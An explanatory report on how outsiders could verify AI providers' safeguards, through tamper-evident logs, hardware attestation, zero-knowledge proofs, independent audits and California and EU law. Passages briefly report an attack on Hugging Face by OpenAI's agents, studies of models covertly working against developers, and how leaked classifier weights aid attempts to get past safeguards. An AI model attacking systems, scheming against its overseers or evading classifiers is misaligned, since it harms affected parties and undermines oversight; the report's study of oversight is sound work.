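A log of an AI provider's safeguards would need different contents from the European database, which records individual decisions. A sudden rise in removals there could mean a stricter rule or just more rule-breaking posts that week. For an AI provider, a record of every refusal would also expose what users had asked. Dated rule changes and weekly counts of refusals in each category would reveal much less and make the cause of a rise easier to find.

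### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A provider that keeps its own change log can edit it. After an incident, it could add a backdated entry or delete an unfavorable one. Website security had a related problem, and the solution is now in everyday use.

A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google, and Google had no routine way to find out. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in response to such cases, puts certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Each log is append-only, so its operator can't change or remove old entries without leaving evidence.

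The evidence comes from hashes, which change whenever the text does. Suppose a log has four entries, with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

The operator signs and publishes this root. If the operator later alters the second entry, *h*₂ and the root both change, and the root no longer matches the copies other people have saved. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies only *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂), from which anyone with the entry can recalculate the root. For a log of a million entries, this proof takes about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of last week's entries in the same order.

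A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the auditor and another to everyone else, so several independent parties need to save the log's root hashes and compare them.

An append-only log also can't force anyone to make an entry. Certificate Transparency addresses this because major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. AI products have no equivalent check. A provider could run an unlogged classifier, and customers' software would still accept the answers.

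### Committing to a classifier without publishing it

A log entry can identify a classifier exactly without revealing it. The provider does this with a hash commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The provider puts the classifier's weights, rules and threshold in three files and adds a long random number to each.
2. It hashes each file to get *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃.
3. It hashes those three codes together to get C, and enters C in the log on the day the classifier goes live.
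4. To reveal only the rules later, it hands over the rules file with its random number, plus *c*₁ and *c*₃.
5. The reader hashes the rules file, combines the result with the other two codes, and checks that the answer is C.

The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, someone who had *c*₃ could hash every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matched.

If the codes match, the provider had written exactly these rules by the date of the entry and hasn't changed them since. This evidence would be valuable after an incident, when a provider has a motive to claim that its rules always covered the case. The commitment doesn't show that the classifier was running, because a provider could commit to a strict classifier and use a lenient one.

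The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who notes the fingerprint can later check that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested. No other provider or host in their sample offers this. However, customers don't run the servers, so they rely on Replicate to serve the files that match the fingerprint. A filter outside the fingerprinted package could also change without affecting the fingerprint.

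### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence of what is actually running. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to prove that a safeguard ran before an AI agent replied:

1. The developer publishes the code of the safeguard, along with a program that passes requests and replies through it.
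2. The hardware loads this program into the enclave and records its hash, *m*.
3. When a user sends request *x* and the agent produces reply *r*, the program computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*).
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* with a key that the developer can't reach.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the published code, and compares *d* with the hash of their own request and reply.

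The researchers altered the safeguard's code, the signed statement or the reply 210 times, and the check detected every change. Running the safeguard inside the enclave increased response times by 34% on average. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for the small ordinary server that would otherwise have been enough.

They also warn against treating an attestation as proof of safety. One of the safeguards they tested, Meta's open safety classifier Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the 46% it missed would have come with equally valid attestations. The classifier ran outside the enclave on a commercial service, so the attestation could show that the program had called it but not which software had responded. The method also requires public code, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting past the safeguard.

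*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model while keeping both the model and the test secret. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record of the result, with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The signed record goes into a public log. When the provider later serves the model to users, a second enclave loads it only if its hash matches the log. The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train on them, and users know that the model answering them is the one that got the published score. This would create a chain of custody from the test to the deployed model, which none of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offers.

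The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). It produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the GPU produced 202. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. When they wrote, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which the largest models require. Safety classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so providers could probably attest to them first.

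Apple already uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records each release of the server software in an append-only log, and the phone encrypts a request so that only a server attesting to a logged release can read it. This is like a browser rejecting an unlogged certificate. An AI provider's app could likewise reject answers from a system with an unlogged classifier. Users would still have to trust the app to make this check, as Apple's customers trust the phone.

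Attestation also requires trust in whoever makes or runs the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the method ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two alternatives to GPUs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to prove a statement to another without revealing anything except that the statement is true. For a safeguard, the statement might be "the classifier committed to in entry 212 gave this request a score of 0.31". This kind of proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware.

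*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole audits. The provider publishes commitments to its training data and weights, and a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the hidden data and model, and the provider returns the result with a proof that the calculation is correct. To measure refusals, the auditor could ask how many of 500 requests score above the classifier's threshold.

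Their examples were much simpler. For $0.42, they checked whether a film recommender was suppressing a given title, to within five percentage points of its true ranking. A copyright check on a set of flower photographs cost $108, and a test that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456. The method reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned data. A provider could leave a class of dangerous requests out of a classifier's training examples and still produce a valid proof of honest training.

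Newer systems can handle language models, including one with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators that proves which model produced a reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system for models whose weights are public. Song, an independent researcher, builds on the same idea as FlashProve but aims to leave the provider's normal serving software unchanged.

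| System | Largest model with reported results | Cost of a proof | Size of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time of ordinary use, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for its main result, with partial tests on larger models | 450 seconds of GPU time | About 8 MB |

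Anyone can check a FlashProve proof in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, but Solberg says a proof checks only one token of the reply by default. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all agree. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, says that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

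A Sable proof covers every token, but the provider has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. That version's first choice of token matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time. A safety classifier converted this way might score some requests near its decision boundary differently, so the auditor would need to measure the converted version's boundary.

Song avoids the conversion by checking a random sample of the original computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. The provider also commits to its hidden system prompt, so it couldn't secretly swap in another. But the first version excludes external classifiers, which would need their own commitment, so a valid proof could accompany an answer that no classifier had checked.

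An auditor needs proofs for only a sample of a classifier's decisions. Suppose a provider records a score for every request and publishes a root covering all of the day's scores, and the auditor then asks for proofs of 299 requests chosen at random. If 1% of the recorded scores came from something other than the committed classifier, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is about 5% (0.99²⁹⁹). At Sable's price, these proofs would cost about $19 a day, compared with $64,000 to prove a million requests. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them, or about two months of these daily audits, would reveal a closed model's weights. A closed classifier would therefore need a method that hides the weights, as FlashProve does.

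This check would miss requests that the provider left out of the record, but the auditor could look for such gaps by using unannounced accounts, as with production logs.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation in another way, by checking only one path through the model's calculations. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older full proof took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. The single-path proof reveals the weights along that path, which a provider of a closed classifier might not accept. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for continuous high-volume use, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it.

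All of these proofs verify only the calculation. If a disguised weapons request scores 0.31, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the classifier produced that score. Determining whether the score should have been higher requires refusal tests and expert judgement.

### What disclosure gives attackers

In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained why it had made a limit on Fable 5 invisible. It said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that invisible ones can be targeted more narrowly. This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try another wording but learns much less from a quietly weakened answer. However, honest users lose the same feedback and can't tell a safeguard from a bug. In the same statement, Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

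That argument is about notices on individual requests. An attacker who reads in a change log that version 7 of a biology classifier went live on 3 March doesn't learn which wordings get through. Other details could help an attacker considerably, so it makes sense to treat them separately, and the table shows one way to divide them.

| Information | Value to an attacker | Who could see it, and when |
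|---|---|---|
| The classifier's subject and the date of a change | Low; a few test requests reveal most of it | Everyone, at once |
| Overall error rates | Some; they suggest how many attempts an attack might need | Everyone, at once, for broad categories |
| The bypass that an update fixes | High while any platform still has the old version | Everyone, once all platforms have the fix |
| Rules and threshold | High; they suggest which disguises to try | The auditor, with a public commitment |
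| Weights | Very high; an attacker could test disguises offline, with no account to ban | The auditor, on the company's premises, with a public commitment |

Delaying the details of a change is most useful when the change fixes a vulnerability. Anthropic's August biology update, which reached the cloud platforms late, loosened a filter. If it had closed a bypass instead, attackers would have learned from a detailed entry on the first day which platforms were still vulnerable. The provider could log the change at once, commit to the wording of the full explanation so that it can't be revised before publication, and publish it by a fixed date so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

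Confidential disclosure is harder to oversee, because a provider can keep an embarrassing error rate secret by claiming it is dangerous information. The provider should state in the log what kind of evidence it is withholding, why, and who has seen it. An auditor who has read the evidence could then publicly object to the secrecy without revealing the contents.

Providers have a strong case for withholding a classifier's weights, because anyone who has them can search at leisure for the classifier's mistakes. Some security engineers would still publish everything, since cryptographers have long published their ciphers and kept only the keys secret. That reasoning doesn't carry over well, because a good cipher stays secure after publication only while an attacker lacks the key, and a classifier has no key. But this difference gives providers no reason to withhold the date of a change or the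 number of harmless requests the classifier blocks.

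## Who audits, who pays and what may be published

An auditor who has read a provider's confidential evidence can object publicly to that evidence being kept secret only if the contract allows it. Even then, the auditor may keep quiet if the provider decides who gets next year's audit. Testers without a contract also depend on the provider, because it can close their accounts.

### Permission to test

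Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine providers they studied restrict benchmarking or might do so. Cohere forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which they could apply to benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would do the same to a university, but these terms give universities little reassurance.

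A provider can also disclose a lot about its models and still restrict testing. Cohere earned 62.9% of the applicable points on the disclosure scorecard, the highest share of the nine providers, but its testing ban is the most explicit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this uncertainty affects research. Some researchers test milder attacks than they would like, or share findings only with close contacts. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

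"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" asks AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from legal action if it follows the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. To stop attackers from claiming the same protection, a company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

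A safeguard auditor probably needs the technical protection more, since a ban would cut short months of monitoring. The safe harbour would also have to cover the unannounced accounts the auditor uses for comparison.

OpenAI offered part of this legal protection before Longpre and colleagues proposed it. In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised to treat security research under the policy as authorised under US computer-crime law and to waive conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers had to keep each vulnerability confidential until OpenAI approved its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Confidentiality is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that a help page misdescribes a filter, because customers rely on the page in the meantime.

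In 2026, Abraham and Bucknall were still calling for a safe harbour, this time one created by regulators. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. Paid auditors might not qualify and would then need a contract that permits the test. Testers should notify the provider only after the test, so that it cannot prepare.

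Data-retention terms can deter testers without forbidding anything. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 deterred ARC Prize Foundation, and protection from lawsuits and suspensions wouldn't have helped in that case.

### Anthropic's evaluators

A contract gives auditors permission but lets the company set the terms. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

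Six days later, Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic told reporters that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

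Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work over a report that Claude's safeguards don't match their description. Faculty may still evaluate Anthropic impartially, but readers of its reports will need to know whether its evaluators answer to managers who also sell Claude projects.

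On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make such evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on commercial business, because its partnership with Anthropic involves 30,000 staff. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it may also want consulting work from those clients.

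METR, the non-profit whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Evaluators who refuse payment can also depend on companies in other ways. The Hugging Face investigators relied on free credits from OpenAI, and any evaluator needs the company's consent to return.

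In October, Anthropic gave METR the most extensive access it has announced. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
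|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Even METR can't see customer data. That may not matter much for its work on the risks from new models, but someone auditing deployed safeguards would need at least some production records.

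METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these publication rights let an auditor disclose. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but can't check much of the reasoning. An audit of safeguards should need less redaction, because the dates of changes and the number of fallbacks would do little to help a competitor build a model.

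### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

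Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a different account, which OpenAI's research leaders gave on October 9. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their public letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

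Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the three say they haven't seen it. This uncertainty is a problem for auditors, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rules on what staff may tell an auditor, which it could do without discussing the three cases.

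### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors. The table is based on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
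| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious projects, but OpenAI wrote that they focus on models "during training and internal use". None would show whether ChatGPT's filters match their published description, and, as thezvi points out, none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

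Critics mostly objected that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI can often approve the members of assessment teams and choose which staff they talk to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

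Apollo's interview terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts Apollo but isn't on OpenAI's approved list. Apollo also can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

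Suppose an auditor of deployed safeguards worked under the same terms, and an engineer mentioned that staff sometimes switch off a filter during outages. The auditor could ask for the outage records or compare the incident times with the results of unannounced tests. If this evidence confirmed the account, the auditor could publish it. Otherwise, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs would be taking a risk by speaking at all.

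### What companies do with the findings

Even an independent audit achieves little if the company ignores it. On November 18, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of whether companies act on outside findings. The researchers behind the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in stages:

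| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results on an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

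Governments and other policymakers had documented responses to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action.

The study counts a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. If an institute reported a jailbreak in March and the provider quietly retrained its classifier in April, the study would record no response. Companies may therefore have acted on some of the 154 findings (86%) recorded as having no response. Outsiders can't tell how many, but if it were half, companies would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

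Change logs could help show whether outside reports lead to fixes. If a provider had to explain each classifier update, it could name any outside report that prompted the change, and the auditor could repeat the original test to check the fix. Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend similar formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. An audit contract could include a simple version of these procedures, giving the company 60 days to answer each finding in writing and requiring the auditor to publish the answers.

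### Who pays and who appoints

A provider can influence an auditor by paying it or, separately, by choosing it. Reuters reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. This concern applies even to reviewers who fund their own work. Payment and selection create different weaknesses, so the auditor needs somewhat different publication rights in each case.

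| Arrangement | Main weakness | What the auditor must be free to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays (Anthropic and Accenture) | A harsh report may cost the auditor its next contract | Findings without approval, the fee, and other business between the two |
| The company chooses, but the auditor uses its own money (Anthropic and METR) | The company can narrow the scope or end access | Findings without approval, and any access the company refused |
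| Companies pay into a fund that chooses the auditor | Companies may influence the fund's board | Findings without the fund's or the company's approval, and who sits on the board |
| A regulator chooses, and companies or taxpayers pay | The regulator may lack expertise or face political pressure | A public report with a reason for each redaction, and a full version for the regulator |

The open letter's ban on pay that depends on findings wouldn't solve the problem of renewal, because an auditor on a flat fee still knows that the company can hire someone else next year. A pooled fund would help only if it also appointed the auditors, preferably for fixed terms. An auditor appointed for three years could write a critical report in the first year and still keep the job for the other two.

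Auditing lacks an organisation that can collect money, appoint auditors and resist pressure from the companies that fund it. This is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so 5% of $200 million could pay for up to ten.

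Whoever pays for the audit, the company will usually want time to fix problems before the auditor publishes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included time for fixes among its seven principles for outside assessments in September. As with change logs, delay is justified only for details that would help attackers. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise a company could suppress a finding by never fixing the problem.

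### What an audit report should state

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for the context readers need to interpret an audit. Auditors would justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They would also report on six subjects: who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

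The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three of the 20 included any information on selection and payment, and each scored 1. The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a sound evaluation could still score badly, but readers couldn't tell from the report whether it was sound.

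*Audit Cards* also recommends that auditors list the events that would make their findings obsolete, such as extensive further training, a changed component or a new use of the system. These resemble the conditions that Brundage and colleagues want listed on audit certificates. An expiry date is still useful in case a change goes unreported.

The entries below are invented. They show what an auditor might state about the biology classifier in the earlier example of a change log.

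| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Biology input classifier, version 7, on the company's own app and API, for ordinary accounts |
| Claim tested | "Fewer than 5% of sessions fall back" |
| Result | 70 of 2,000 randomly chosen sessions fell back (3.5%; 95% interval 2.8% to 4.4%) |
| Access | Session counts for April, and the classifier's rules and threshold; no customer conversations |
| Appointment and pay | The company chose the auditor and paid a flat fee; the auditor has no other business with it |
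| Redactions | The threshold; no conclusion depends on it |
| Valid until | The company changes the classifier, threshold or routing, or September 30 at the latest |
| Not checked | Cloud platforms, approved researchers' accounts, and how many forbidden requests the classifier misses |
| Corrections | A named contact, and a public list of corrections |

The company could accurately announce that an independent auditor had confirmed its fallback rate, but it couldn't cite the report as evidence that the classifier stops dangerous requests, because the auditor listed that as unchecked.

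## What the law requires of published safeguards

A company that cited such a report as proof that its classifier stops dangerous requests might be breaking the law, depending on the harm involved. The newest AI laws deal mainly with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Under them, a company can be fined for a false statement about how well its filter blocks weapons requests, but usually not for one about how often the same filter stops homework questions. Consumer protection law can cover both statements, but it doesn't generally require a provider to describe its safeguards.

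### False statements under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. With each new or "substantially modified" model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can include this summary in a system card.

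The report on each model must also state any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. An ordinary usage policy would probably be enough, because the law doesn't require the report to list which banned uses the system blocks.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore appears to leave out hacking by humans, which is what a classifier that blocks requests for exploits is meant to prevent. As a result, the law probably covers claims about a biology filter better than claims about a cybersecurity filter.

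Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so it should also apply to a help page. Suppose a company writes that its biological weapons classifier checks every request, but staff have switched it off for one cloud platform. That statement would be false, and it concerns how the company manages a catastrophic risk.

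The company could still avoid a penalty if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added this exception while the bill was passing and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. An auditor can't sue, but can make the exception harder to use by telling the company in writing that the page is wrong, because a company that then left the page unchanged for another three months would struggle to claim good faith.

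Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Attorney General could therefore check a suspicious claim against the unredacted version during that time.

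SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause. The list of recipients does not include outside auditors, so an engineer who told METR that a filter was off would not get this protection.

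The duty to report incidents is even narrower. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger it, because most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model can also be reportable, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. Any report a company files is exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

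### California's registered auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Companies don't have to undergo audits, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. According to the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an auditor to operate in the state. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary.

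SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. An earlier version would have given a certified company a defence against lawsuits over harm. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so companies have less reason to pay for one. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards, but still opposed the bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws.

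From January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main conditions. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limits and how the company should fix any deficiencies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brings the preparations forward, with deadlines of May 2027 for the designation criteria and December 2027 for the next steps towards the registry.

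These laws would do little for someone checking a help page. Checking Anthropic's statement that users see a notice at every fallback doesn't appear to be a covered audit unless the statement corresponds to a duty under state law. The annual reports that SB 813 requires from designated organisations cover their methods, governance and funding, but not what they found at each company, so a customer couldn't use them to learn whether a provider passed.

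California may go further, since the executive order asked for advice on requiring independent verification of published frameworks and risk assessments. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include baseline standards set by the state and mandatory outside testing during training, development and deployment. These proposals date from November 18, 2026, and none is law.

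### Europe's records and fines

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more information than SB 53 does, but the public gets little of it. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including test results and the acceptable use policy, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers must also tell companies that build products on a model about its capabilities and limits, but they only have to give the public a summary of the training content.

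Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter has companies update their model documentation when the relevant facts change and keep old versions for ten years. Its safety chapter lists refusal training and filters on requests and answers as possible protections against systemic risks, including help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks. A company that relies on a biology classifier would describe it in a report to the AI Office, and would have to update the report if it had reason to believe a change had materially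 undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. It would publish summaries only where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also normally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some evaluators free access. They may not train on these evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who test within the Code's conditions. This gives the selected evaluators much of the legal and technical protection that researchers have requested from AI companies since 2024.

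Abraham and Bucknall argue that the European rules still apply mainly to the model, although much of what users experience depends on the software around it. The Commission has published an indicative threshold, based on computing power, for when a modification is substantial, but it applies mostly to fine-tuning. A provider can rewrite a system prompt or change a classifier's cutoff with almost no computing power.

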